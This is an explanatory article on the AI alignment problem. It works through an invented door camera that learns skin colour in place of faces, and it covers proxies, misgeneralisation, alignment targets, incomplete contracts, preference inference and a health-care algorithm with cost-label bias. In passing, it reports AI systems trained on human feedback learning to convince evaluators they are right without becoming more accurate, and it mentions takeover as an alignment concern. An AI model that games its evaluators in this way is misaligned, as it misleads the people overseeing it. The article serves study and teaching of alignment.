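# The alignment problem: the gap between what a controller intends and what a machine-learned system optimises

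## What the alignment problem says

The alignment problem is the difficulty of getting an AI system to do what the people in charge of it want. Researchers often describe it as a gap between the intentions, goals and preferences of the people who control the system and the objective that the system ends up optimising after learning from data. For example, a system meant to tell faces apart might learn to tell skin colours apart instead. Even if it does this very accurately, it is not doing what its owners wanted.

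The *controller* is the person or organisation whose wishes the system should carry out. That may be the company that trained it, a firm that installed it or someone typing a request, and they can want different things. *Aligned with Whom?* calls the question of whether a system accomplishes its operator's goals "direct alignment". The gap between what a controller intends and what a system optimises is a problem of this kind. The article treats the system's effects on everyone else as a separate problem, which it calls "social alignment".

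*Intention* here means whatever the controller wants from the system, written down or not. Nobody can observe it directly, and the word can cover an instruction, the purpose behind it or a result the controller would have approved of. This makes it easy to decide after the fact what someone "must have" intended. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026), a critique of the whole concept of alignment, therefore holds that researchers should specify the target before they look at outcomes.

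The remaining terms, *machine-learned system* and *objective*, make sense only once it is clear how training works.

### Training a door camera

Suppose a firm wants a camera that unlocks the office door for enrolled staff and recognises them by their faces. The firm keeps a roster of staff photographs and adds to it whenever someone joins. (Firm and camera are invented, for illustration.)

A programmer could try to write the rule by hand, with instructions to find the eyes, measure the distance between them and compare the result with the roster. Anyone who reads code could then check which features the camera uses. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review advised by more than 100 experts, explains that a deep learning model learns its task from data rather than from hand-written instructions.

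The installer collects photographs of people at the door and gives each photograph a *label*, "admit" or "refuse". A photograph with its label is an *example*. The *model* is a neural network, a long calculation that passes a picture through many layers and produces a score for "admit". How the layers transform the picture depends on the model's *parameters*, a very large set of adjustable numbers. Most of them are weights, which set how strongly one part of the network affects the next. The parameters start at random values, so the first scores are random too.

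A *loss function* then measures how far the scores are from the labels as a single number. The number is high if the model gives a high "admit" score to someone labelled "refuse", and low if score and label agree. An algorithm called *gradient descent* works out whether a small increase in each parameter would raise or lower the loss, and shifts the parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this many times, usually on a small batch of photographs, until the loss stops falling. The installer then freezes the parameters and mounts the camera.

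Nothing in this procedure refers to faces. The loss depends only on scores and labels, so any two calculations that give the same scores on those photographs have the same loss. The optimisation also produces the network's internal features, such as edges in the early layers and more complex patterns in the deeper ones, without a programmer specifying them.

Now suppose that in the installer's photographs all the enrolled staff are light-skinned and all the strangers are dark-skinned. The rules "open if the face is on the roster" and "open if the skin is light" both give the right answer for every photograph. If training happens to arrive at the second rule, the installer will see a perfect score, even on spare photographs from the same collection. But once the camera is in use, the door opens for a light-skinned stranger and stays shut for a newly hired dark-skinned engineer whose photograph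 is on the roster.

The camera reliably performs a task that nobody set, whereas a dirty lens would produce more or less random errors. It would have been misaligned even if no stranger had come by and the firm had hired nobody for a year. According to the critique *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, recent working definitions count unintended behaviour as misalignment whether or not it causes harm. The racial element is part of the problem too. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) calls fairness and bias in machine learning "fundamentally alignment problems". Its example is an employer who wants software to separate job applicants by ability and gets software that separates them by gender or race.

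Some systems learn from *reward* instead of labels. In reinforcement learning, the model, usually called an *agent*, observes its surroundings and acts, and a reward function gives a numerical score for how well it is doing. Training changes the parameters to make actions that brought more reward more likely. Developers first train chatbots to predict text, with a loss that is high when the model gave a low probability to the word that came next. They then refine the model on examples of good answers and on rewards, which may come from people's ratings or from automatic checks of mathematics and code. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) fits all of these methods into one scheme, in which training always has a loss function and a distribution of data to compute it on. In this scheme, reward is a loss with its sign reversed.

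### From intention to behaviour

Between what the firm wanted and what the door does there is a chain with four links.

| Link | In the door camera |
| --- | --- |
| Intention | Open for enrolled staff, going by their faces |
| Training objective | Low loss on the installer's labelled photographs |
| Learned rule | Open if the skin is light |
| Behaviour | Opens for light-skinned strangers, stays shut for new dark-skinned staff |

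The training objective is a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what the controller wants. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua define the alignment problem as the gap between the true objective and this proxy, and they count the data as part of the proxy, along with the loss function. In their example, a cow detector trained and tested only on cows in grassy fields may rely on the grass and miss a cow on sand, even though the loss function was right. They also give a case where the gap can close. If the task is to prove a precisely stated theorem and a sound proof checker decides what counts as success, the criterion and the desired result are the same, but door cameras have no equivalent of a proof checker.

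Another reason the training objective does not fully determine the learned rule is that many rules can reach the same loss, and training returns only one of them. *Misaligned by Design* (2025), a paper on incentives in machine learning, defines two kinds of alignment for classifiers. A classifier has *internal alignment* if training yields a model that does as well as possible on the loss function it was given. It has *external alignment* if the loss function leads to a model that, together with a rule for turning its scores into decisions, serves the human user as well as possible. The skin-colour camera has internal alignment on the installer's photographs but lacks external alignment. Training it for longer on the same photographs would not help, because its loss is already as low as it can go.

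A door camera's behaviour depends on the rule it has learned and on who comes to the door. If the visitors are like the people in the training photographs, a camera that goes by skin colour behaves the same as one that goes by faces. A month of good behaviour with such visitors is therefore weak evidence about which one the firm has bought.

### Two meanings of "objective"

"The system's objective" can mean either the function that training maximises or minimises, or whatever the trained model pursues in use. Much writing on the subject treats the two as the same. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law paper, cites a definition of the objective function as a "master specification" that determines what goals the system will have. That definition implies that nothing can go wrong once the developers have chosen the function. The door camera is a counterexample. Its loss function rewarded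 correct admissions, but training produced a skin-colour detector.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo et al., 2022) explains that gradient descent selects for low training loss and for whatever the learning method happens to favour, such as simplicity. Neither is the same as selecting for goals that people would want. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) uses the term *outer alignment* for closing the gap between the programmers' intended goal and the loss function. It uses *inner alignment* for closing the gap between the loss function and the objective of a trained model that has one of its own.

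The camera maps pictures to scores and has no goal, so saying that it "optimises for light skin" is a figure of speech. The phrase might be literally true of a system that plans and acts over many steps, but whether it is true of a given system is an empirical question.

### From Wiener to the 2026 safety report

Concern about this gap predates the term "alignment problem". In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960), a mathematician at MIT, compared two types of game-playing program. The simpler type assigns fixed numerical weights to pieces, mobility and similar factors. The other uses the record of past games to look for the weights that best match the wins. After 10 to 20 hours of this, a checkers program could beat its programmer. Wiener concluded that designers were losing "an effective understanding of many of the stages" by which their machines reached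 decisions.

Wiener thought people most need to be sure of the purpose they put into a machine when it acts too fast for anyone to step in. That purpose should be the one they really desire and "not merely a colorful imitation of it". One of his examples is a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, which might bankrupt its owner with unsalable bottles before he learned that he should have stopped it. Another is a machine that learns from war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points at the cost of national survival. In both examples the fault lies in the purpose people supplied. Wiener's warning does not cover a machine that learns something other than the purpose it was given.

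*'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) dates the phrase "AI alignment" to around 2016 and says it began among researchers concerned with very advanced future systems. One of the first documents to use it was *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute paper by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues. It asked how to keep the behaviour of learning systems in line with their operators' interests. The paper described two obstacles, the difficulty of specifying the right objective function and the difficulty of building systems that stay safe when that function does not quite match the designers' intentions.

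Taylor and colleagues also retold, as a parable, a story very similar to the door camera example. In the story, the US army trained a network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones, and it did suspiciously well. All the Soviet tanks had been photographed in sunshine and all the American ones under cloud, and the network was sorting the pictures by brightness. A footnote gives a better-attested case from the computer scientist Tom Dietterich, whose laboratory trained a classifier to identify bugs on microscope slides. The classifier was remarkably accurate, but it had learned the size of the bubbles in the slides, which varied with the day each slide was made.

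Two years later, in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues asked how developers can create agents that behave as the user intends. They noted that most real tasks, unlike video games, do not come with a score. The user often has only an implicit grasp of the task, so there is no finished specification to give the agent. They considered only one agent and one user, and left aside whose preferences should count.

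The term has since spread, and Jha and colleagues identify three ideals behind it. A system may count as aligned because it does its task reliably, because it does not worsen bad social trends, or because it does not optimise for undesirable effects, up to and including a takeover. The door camera fails on the first ideal and, because of whom it locks out, on the second, while the third hardly applies to it.

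The International AI Safety Report (Bengio et al.) describes two ways misalignment can arise. The first is *goal misspecification*, where the goal a developer or user gives the system is an imperfect proxy for the one they intended. In the report's example, people gave AI systems feedback on their answers, and the systems got better at convincing the evaluators they were right without becoming right more often. The second is *goal misgeneralisation*, where a model draws the wrong general lesson from its training data. In the example for this, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin in a game, and the coin was always in the same place during training. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

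Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in the survey *AI Alignment*, add that misgeneralisation can happen even with a perfect reward, and that in practice it is sometimes hard to distinguish from the effects of a flawed reward. Their example is a chatbot trained to be harmless, honest and helpful that still gives out harmful details. If the training process would have scored that answer low, the model has generalised badly, but if the people doing the scoring tended to reward answers that seemed more helpful, the model is giving the kind of answer they rewarded.

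The door camera is ambiguous in the same way. Every label was correct, so by the safety report's distinction the failure looks like misgeneralisation, though of a rule and not of a goal. But Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua count the photographs as part of the proxy, so by their account the firm specified the wrong thing when it chose them. The description affects what people try next. Those who see misgeneralisation look for a training method that favours faces over skin colour, while those who see a badly specified proxy photograph more people.

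## What the controller wants

Both groups assume that the firm's own wishes are clear. Suppose the firm dismisses an engineer but nobody deletes her photograph from the roster. Later that day she comes back and looks into the camera. The instruction was to open the door for people on the roster, which still includes her, but the firm surely meant something else.

### Six things a machine could align with

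*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020), a philosophy paper from the AI company DeepMind, separates six targets that people confuse when they talk about alignment. This part of the paper mostly considers one person and one machine. The examples in the last column are invented.

| Align with | The machine does | At the door |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instructions | What the controller tells it to do | Opens for everyone on the roster, including the dismissed engineer |
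| Expressed intentions | What the controller means | Refuses her, because "staff" meant current staff |
| Revealed preferences | What the controller's behaviour suggests it prefers | Does as the receptionists have always done |
| Informed preferences | What the controller would want if rational and well informed | Stays shut on hot days, though staff like to prop it open, because they don't know about the thefts |
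| Interests | What is objectively good for the controller | Turns away a manager who comes back to work at midnight for the tenth night running |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as a person or society defines it | Opens for everyone in a fire and never goes by skin colour, whatever the firm wants |

Few researchers want a machine that follows instructions literally. The usual warning is King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold. Doing what the controller means requires much more information. The camera would need information about what a dismissal is and the fact that it ends a person's right to come in. Gabriel thinks this might require a complete model of human language and interaction, including the culture and institutions that give words their implied meaning. Even then, the firm may have no intention about a particular case, and a very fast machine cannot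 stop to ask. The intention may also be bad. If the firm wants to keep out an employee who is organising a union, a camera that follows the firm's intentions will help.

Where the firm has given no direction, the camera could use revealed preferences, learning from recordings of how receptionists handled the door. But recordings contain only what happened, so if the building has never caught fire, the camera can't learn from them what the door should do in a fire. People also do things that are foolish or unjust. If the receptionists wave light-skinned visitors through and ask dark-skinned ones for identification, a camera that followed this preference would end up close to the skin-colour rule. Gabriel warns that preference data can reflect "entrenched discrimination".

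Asking what the firm would want if it were rational and well informed removes some errors, but somebody then has to decide what counts as an error, so the method no longer rests on observation alone. It also does not remove malice. Gabriel, following Hume, points out that a person can be fully informed and good at choosing means to their ends, whatever those ends are.

People disagree less about well-being than about which ends are rational. Most would count health, security and education as part of it. A machine that looked after its controller's interests would at least not help the controller harm themselves. But nobody is entitled to everything in their interest. The firm might benefit from stopping the dismissed engineer from collecting the wages it owes her, but it has no right to do so.

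Gabriel favours values, in the form of principles, because principles can combine the other targets. Mill's harm principle, for instance, leaves people free to act as they like unless they harm someone else. Similarly, the firm could decide who is on the roster but could not have the door sort people by race. This leaves open which principles to use and who should choose them.

If the firm means well, the skin-colour camera fails nearly all of these standards. It does not even follow instructions, since it refuses people on the roster. It does match the firm's revealed preferences if the receptionists were biased.

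### What nobody writes down

Nobody at the firm wrote down that skin colour, hats or the colour of the wall behind the visitor must not decide who gets in, or that the door should stay shut when someone holds a printed photograph up to the lens. The list of such requirements is endless, and a human receptionist would not need it.

Employers have always had this difficulty, which economists and lawyers study as the problem of incomplete contracts. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* develops the comparison with AI. A complete contract would specify what a worker receives for every action in every circumstance, so the worker's incentives would match the employer's aims exactly. People can rarely, if ever, write one. Even an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

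Contracts have gaps for several reasons, most of which also apply to reward functions. The people writing a contract cannot think of everything, and because thinking of more cases and writing them down takes effort, they eventually stop. They leave some things out because no court could check them. The counterpart in machine learning is a wish that nobody knows how to turn into a working reward, such as "recognise people the way a good receptionist does". Sometimes the parties to a contract leave a gap on purpose, because they expect to know more later and plan to renegotiate or let a judge decide. The paper concludes that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

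Adding clauses can even make things worse. The economists Holmström and Milgrom studied jobs in which one task is easy to measure and another is hard, and found that strong rewards for the measurable task draw effort away from the other. Teachers whose pay depends on test scores will spend more time on test preparation and less on creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary may lead to better teaching. Similarly, if a firm scored its camera on how fast it opened the door for staff, the door might open sooner but the checks might get worse.

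Incomplete contracts between people work because courts, customs and conscience fill the gaps. The paper borrows an example from robotics. A robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room and receives a reward for each box. Later, a vase of water stands in its path, and the robot knocks it over because the reward function does not cover vases. A woman paid by the box, under a contract that also does not mention vases, would walk around it. She knows that she might have to pay for the damage or lose her job, and she would probably feel ashamed. In effect, her contract has an extra clause about avoiding such damage, which lawyers call an *implied term*.

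Programmers cannot easily replace this with a general rule such as "disturb as little as possible". If the boxes hold medical equipment that trauma patients urgently need, breaking the vase hardly matters. But it does matter if those patients hold the vase sacred and think that breaking it will anger the gods. According to *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, a machine would need to predict which actions the people around it would condemn and treat that prediction as a reason against them.

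Language models have made the prediction much easier than it was in 2018, when the paper came out. A current chatbot will readily explain that one should go around the vase. But a system can say this and still give the vase no weight when it acts. The door camera cannot even make the prediction, because it has learned only from pictures and labels. LaCroix (2022), in *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, argues that robust alignment requires language, which lets people express an unlimited number of things with a limited vocabulary. With labels, the installer can express only "admit" and "refuse", and cannot give a reason for either.

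Noticing an unstated wish and acting on it does not always fulfil it. In an example from *Aligned with Whom?*, a developer called Ted builds software to screen job applicants. He wants no racial bias, so he leaves race out of the training data. The data are still biased, and the software picks up the bias through names, addresses and places of education. Ted could have written "race must not matter" in the specification and still got the same result.

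### Why watching people is not enough

If people cannot write down everything they want, perhaps a machine could work it out from what they do. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, an algorithm tries to do this by inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. But people make mistakes, so the algorithm has to work out both what they want and how they go wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone is not enough to determine both.

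Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person in two parts. The *reward function* R represents what the person wants, and gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1. The *planner* p represents how the person goes about getting it, including all their skill and biases. It takes a reward function and returns a *policy* π, which specifies what the person does in every situation. The algorithm has to find a planner and a reward function such that p(R) = π. To make this as easy as possible, Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the algorithm is given the exact policy.

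Observing a policy does not narrow down the reward function at all. For any reward function R, the policy could have come from a planner that ignores R and always returns that policy. Any behaviour is therefore compatible with any wants. People may not work like this, but the same ambiguity arises with some planners that do respond to the reward.

Suppose a receptionist opens the door for every employee and keeps it shut for every stranger. Here is one reward function that would explain this, next to its negative.

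| Who is at the door | Action | R | −R |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Employee | Open | 1 | −1 |
| Employee | Keep shut | −1 | 1 |
| Stranger | Open | −1 | 1 |
| Stranger | Keep shut | 1 | −1 |

A planner that maximises R opens the door for the employee, because 1 is more than −1, and keeps it shut for the stranger. A planner that minimises −R does the same, because −1 is less than 1. So the receptionist may want staff in and strangers out and be good at her job, or she may want the reverse and do the opposite of what she wants every time.

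The same trick works for any planner and any reward. Let −p be the planner that reverses the signs of a reward function before using it, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then (−p)(−R) = p(R). More observation does not help, since both explanations predict the same response to every possible visitor. But they have opposite implications for what would help the receptionist. A machine that adopted −R and pursued it competently would let in every stranger and lock out the staff.

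A preference for simple explanations gives little reason to reject the perverse receptionist, even if that explanation seems far-fetched. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the planner and the reward function. Reversing two signs adds very little to a program, at least in any reasonable programming language, so the perverse explanation is about as simple as the sensible one.

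They also make a stronger conjecture, that the sensible explanation is more complicated than some of the absurd ones, such as that the person wants nothing and just follows the policy. One of their arguments is that a sensible explanation must include how strong each bias is in each situation, and that people disagree about what is rational. This argument is not conclusive, because human behaviour is complicated, and a complicated explanation might still be the shortest way to generate it. The sign reversal does not depend on the conjecture.

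The rival explanations can also both be ordinary. In another of their examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house. Only four tens would beat her, which is unlikely, but Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want to win the money and think the odds favour her. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and take his confidence as a sign that he has the better hand. The two rewards are exact opposites in this hand, but she calls either way. An observer could learn more from a hand in which Alice knew Bob's cards, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people who read each other's motives in this way already make many assumptions.

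*Normative assumptions* are beliefs about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and observation alone cannot supply them. *Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) gives examples. One is that people are at least weakly rational, which is enough to rule out the perverse receptionist. Another is that people often fail to think of actions they have never seen. A third is that anchoring, where an irrelevant number affects how much someone will pay, is a bias in a given case rather than a preference.

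Armstrong stresses that the result does not make it impossible to know what people want. In the optimistic scenario, a few labelled examples of biases and preferences let an algorithm start making sense of everything else people have written on the subject, from psychology papers to fiction. In the pessimistic scenario, biases and preferences are so entangled that the examples do not carry over to new cases, and a more intelligent algorithm would do no better.

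Chatbots trained on such writing can usually tell an ordinary wish from an ordinary mistake, which is some evidence for the optimistic scenario. It is harder to tell them apart in other cases, such as when a receptionist asks dark-skinned visitors for identification more often than other visitors. People at the firm might disagree about whether this is a bias the firm would want to correct or a preference it would defend.

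### Whose intention counts

The door camera has more than one possible controller. Its manufacturer might want to keep the pictures to train the next model. The firm might want a record of who arrives late, while the employees would prefer a door that opens quickly and keeps no records. A courier doesn't control the camera, but has good reason to care whether it classifies him as an intruder.

Definitions of alignment often pass over the question of who the controller is. *Aligned with Whom?* points out that Paul Christiano's definition of "intent alignment" names a single operator, while Stuart Russell and Brian Christian write about "our" objectives or what "we" want without specifying who that is. The paper uses "operator" for whoever creates, operates and controls a system, and acknowledges that these could be different parties.

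Even with a single operator, a definition based on the operator's goals can give odd results, because the same software can count as a different kind of failure depending on what the operator wants. In another of the article's examples, Mark builds a recommendation system that maximises engagement on a social network, and it increases political polarisation. In one version, Mark is dismayed, so the system has failed him and the problem is direct alignment. In another, he finds out and carries on, so the system is doing what he wants and the problem is social alignment.

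Likewise, a racist landlord who wanted to keep dark-skinned people out could buy the same door camera and be satisfied with it. If alignment means matching the controller's intentions, that camera is aligned.

LaCroix (2026) argues in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* that alignment is always relative to some *principal*, the economists' word for someone who delegates a task. LaCroix distinguishes "shareholders", who build, buy, regulate or use a system, from "stakeholders", the people it affects. Many people are both, but the most serious failures arise when the two groups are separate.

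Predictive policing is the main example. Police want to know where crime will happen, but the system learns from arrest records, which largely reflect where police have patrolled. It sends more officers to those areas, where they make more arrests, and those arrests go into the next round of training data. The residents bear the consequences and are the least able to correct the model.

LaCroix therefore thinks it is a mistake to talk of "solving" alignment. It is better to ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and with what trade-offs. Answering that takes institutions such as independent audits, public consultation and ways to contest decisions. LaCroix also proposes that alignment gets harder as systems become more general, spread to more settings and affect more kinds of people, but argues for this hypothesis from the structure of the problem without measuring it.

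Gabriel accepts that people will keep disagreeing about morality and looks for fair ways to choose principles anyway. One is to start from what people with different outlooks already accept, such as basic human rights. Another is the philosopher John Rawls's *veil of ignorance*, a thought experiment in which people choose rules without knowing their own beliefs or place in society. Someone who might turn out to be either the light-skinned stranger or the dark-skinned engineer would be unlikely to choose a door that opens according to skin colour.

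A third way is to combine individual views, for instance by voting, but Condorcet described a problem with this in 1785. With three options, one majority can prefer A to B, another B to C, and a third C to A, which leaves no overall ranking. *Aligned with Whom?* therefore proposes that systems need only respect a partial ranking, made up of the choices on which society generally agrees.

Defenders of the single-controller definition can reply that nobody yet knows how to make a system reliably serve even one controller, and that systems serving many people will need the same ability. *Aligned with Whom?* lends this some support. It divides direct alignment into determining the goal, conveying it to the system and getting the system to carry it out. It holds that social alignment faces the same difficulties, except that determining the goal now involves everyone the system affects.

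Even if the staff, the couriers and the neighbours all agreed that the door should open based on people's faces and never their skin colour, the installer would still have to turn that agreement into photographs and labels, and might end up with a camera that responds to skin colour. LaCroix likewise says that agreement on a fair procedure would not prevent imperfect proxies or make a system's workings easier to inspect.

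This is a good reason to study the case of a single controller, but not a reason for society to put off the other problems until that one is solved. A method that made cameras do exactly what their buyers wanted would help the racist landlord as much as the firm. A city could also ban face-recognising doors without knowing how to train them.

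## How an intention becomes a training objective

Suppose the firm has decided it wants a door that opens for current staff, identifying them by their faces. To train a camera, the installer still has to choose photographs, labels and a loss function, and each choice replaces part of what the firm wants with something a computer can calculate.

### The wish and the calculation side by side

Let X be the picture of a visitor and Y the right answer, meaning whether that person should get in. The camera system d looks at X and decides whether to open. Let u(d(X), Y) be what that decision is worth to the firm when the right answer is Y. The firm wants the system with the highest expected worth, averaged over everyone who will come to the door:

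E_use [ u(d(X), Y) ]

The installer can only search for the model f with the lowest average loss on the photographs:

E_photos [ ℓ(f(X), Y′) ]

Here f(X) is the model's score, Y′ is the label on the photograph, and ℓ is the loss function. Besides changing the sign, the installer has made three substitutions.

| | What the firm wants | What training uses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cases | Everyone who will come to the door | The photographs the installer took |
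| Right answer | Y: this person works here now | Y′: this person was on the roster on labelling day |
| Worth of an answer | u: what the decision is worth to the firm | ℓ: how far the score is from the label |

Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, call the first objective the ideal specification and the second the design specification. They add a third, the revealed specification, which is what the system does in use. In their view, machine learning has advanced fastest where a good enough proxy was easy to find. For instance, predicting the next word turned out to be a powerful but imperfect proxy for responding sensibly.

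The choice of photographs changes which average the installer computes. Suppose 100 people come to the door in a month: 50 light-skinned employees, 40 dark-skinned strangers, 6 light-skinned strangers and 4 newly hired dark-skinned employees. A camera that goes by skin colour gets 90 right, while one that goes by faces could get all 100. But the installer's photographs contain only the first two groups, and neither camera makes a mistake on those. Adding ten thousand more photographs of the same two groups would make the installer's average more precise without bringing it closer to the firm's average.

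Even correct photographs can have the wrong labels. If the installer labels from a roster that still includes the dismissed engineer, her photograph will be labelled "admit" even though the firm wants the system to refuse her. Amazon had a subtler version of this problem with a tool for rating résumés. According to Rudner and Toner, the company trained it on the résumés of people it had hired in the past, which made similarity to those people a proxy for being a strong candidate. The tool learned to give lower ratings to résumés with phrases such as "women's chess club captain". It is unclear how much Amazon used it in practice.

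### A label that measured spending

The best-documented case of a bad label comes from American health care. The evidence is old, with patient records from 2013 to 2015 and a study published in 2019, but few outsiders have seen a commercial system so fully, including its inputs, label, scores and what later happened to the people it scored.

Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra nursing and more appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems use software to find the patients who need them most. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one widely used product among 6,079 Black and 43,539 white insured patients at a large academic hospital. The software gave each patient a risk score based on the previous year's insurance claims. Patients at or above the 97th percentile qualified automatically,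 and the hospital asked doctors to consider enrolling their other patients at or above the 55th.

The developers wanted to predict health needs, but insurance databases don't record need, so they used total medical spending in the following year as the label. The software predicted spending well for both Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients' care went on to cost $5,147 a year and white patients' care $4,995.

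At the 97th percentile, however, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, while white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, anaemia, kidney failure and high blood pressure than white patients with the same score. They cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of conditions, so an accurate forecast of cost was bound to understate how ill they were. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty makes it harder to get to a doctor, and that doctors' biases and patients' distrust also reduce how much care people receive. The developers had left race out of the inputs, but this did not stop the forecast from understating Black patients' illness.

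To estimate the effect on places in the programme, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until Black and white patients at the threshold were equally ill. This raised the simulated share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They then trained three new models in the same way on the same kind of data, changing only the label. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3%.

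| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The three labels appear to differ little on the usual measures of accuracy. A reader comparing the first two columns might reasonably choose cost, which is well measured and easy to obtain. The programme was partly meant to save money, and an industry evaluation of ten such products had used cost as its measure of accuracy. Cost would have been the right label for an insurer that cared only about spending, but the software's stated purpose was to find people with complex health needs.

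The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data, covering about 3.7 million patients, and confirmed the result. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then kept the inputs and training method but replaced the label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, and the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

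The company, Optum, still called the researchers' conclusion "misleading", according to a news report in the AI Incident Database, because the cost model was only one of several things that doctors were meant to consider. But Obermeyer and colleagues' data showed that doctors corrected only a small part of the problem. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random among those with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and picking those with the worst predicted health among them would have given 26.9%.

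New York's regulators told Optum to stop using the algorithm or provide evidence against the study, as Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias* reported. In 2024 the US health department issued a rule on discrimination in health care that, according to Fierce Healthcare, requires hospitals and insurers to take steps to assess whether the algorithms they use in patient care draw on information related to race, sex, age and similar characteristics. The cost algorithm did not use race as an input, so checking the inputs for race would not have identified the problem.

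Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) prove in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* that when a model is trained on a proxy, an extra input can improve its predictions of the proxy but worsen its predictions of what the proxy stands for. Their example is a model that is meant to predict crime but learns from arrests. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. If neighbourhood has little effect on how people behave, that person has probably committed fewer offences, because each offence there is more likely to lead to an arrest. For the same reason, they are more likely to be arrested again. A model that uses the neighbourhood will therefore predict arrests better, but it will raise its estimate for the person who is less likely to offend.

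In the simplest version of the theorem, an input does harm if, among people who are alike on the other inputs, it rises with the proxy and falls with the true outcome, or the reverse. If the proxy differs from the true outcome only by random noise, more information generally helps. In practice, it is hard to tell which case applies. A developer can calculate how an input relates to arrests, but must rely on an assumption about how the data arose to infer how it relates to unrecorded crimes.

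### A loss function that states the right preference

Suppose now that the photographs and labels are fine. The firm thinks letting in a stranger is 99 times as bad as making an employee wait, but an ordinary loss function weights the two errors equally. Engineers often correct for such a difference by reweighting the loss, which here would mean multiplying the loss on strangers by 99. *Misaligned by Design* shows that this can backfire, using chest X-rays in which missing a case of pneumonia is 99 times as bad as a false alarm.

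There are two ways to build that preference into a system. In weighted training, the loss on every pneumonia case counts 99 times as much from the start. The alternative is to train with the ordinary loss and adjust the answers afterwards. If the ordinary model gives a probability q of pneumonia, and the only alternative is no pneumonia, the adjusted figure is

p = 99q / (99q + 1 − q)

An X-ray with a 10% chance of pneumonia gets an adjusted figure of 92%, and one with a 1% chance gets 50%. A doctor who acts on adjusted figures above 50% therefore acts whenever the real probability is above 1%, as the 99-to-1 preference requires. An ideal model would give the same answers under either method.

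The researchers tried both methods on chest X-rays, with a deep neural network, and on CIFAR, a standard benchmark of small everyday images, with a transformer. In each test they made one class count 99 times as much as any other and trained five times with each method. They scored both methods on new images by the weighted loss, which weighted training is designed to minimise. The last column gives the change in the value of the final classifications under the same preference.

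| Class with 99 times the weight | Loss after weighted training | Loss after later adjustment | Reduction | Gain in decisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 7.0% | 5.8% |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 0.370 | 0.347 | 6.2% | 2.3% |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.401 | 0.383 | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Infiltration (cloudy patches) | 0.214 | 0.211 | 1.4% | 0.0% |
| Cat (CIFAR-10) | 0.033 | 0.024 | 27.3% | 0.1% |
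| Maple tree (CIFAR-100) | 0.188 | 0.159 | 15.4% | 0.9% |

Later adjustment always gave a lower weighted loss than weighted training. Except for infiltration, even its worst run had a lower loss than the best run of weighted training. It improved actual decisions less, and sometimes not at all, because a better probability often leads to the same classification.

The 99-to-1 ratio correctly stated the researchers' preference, since they judged the results by it. The model trained on that ratio still did worse by that standard.

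Their explanation is that a classifier has two tasks, *learning* what the pictures reveal about each case and *choosing* an answer given what it has learned. The weights are right for choosing, but they can reduce how much learning lowers the loss. In an invented example, half of a group of patients have pneumonia, and the model cannot tell which half. With ordinary training, its best output is 50% for everyone. If it learns to sort the patients into two equal piles, one where 10% have pneumonia and one where 90% do, its loss falls by 53%. With 99-to-1 weights, its best output is 99% for everyone before the sorting, and 92% for one pile and 99.9% for the other afterwards. The loss falls by only 31%. The model learns the same distinction in both cases, but gradient descent works by reducing the loss, so weighted training pushes the model less strongly towards learning it.

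Making all the weights larger does not solve this, because engineers would normally offset it by taking smaller steps in training. The argument has exceptions, however. At extreme probabilities, the weighted loss can reward learning more than the ordinary loss does, so weighting might help where the first steps of learning are very easy. Weighted training also clearly beat ordinary training when no adjustment was made, so weighting is the better choice for an engineer who plans to skip the adjustment.

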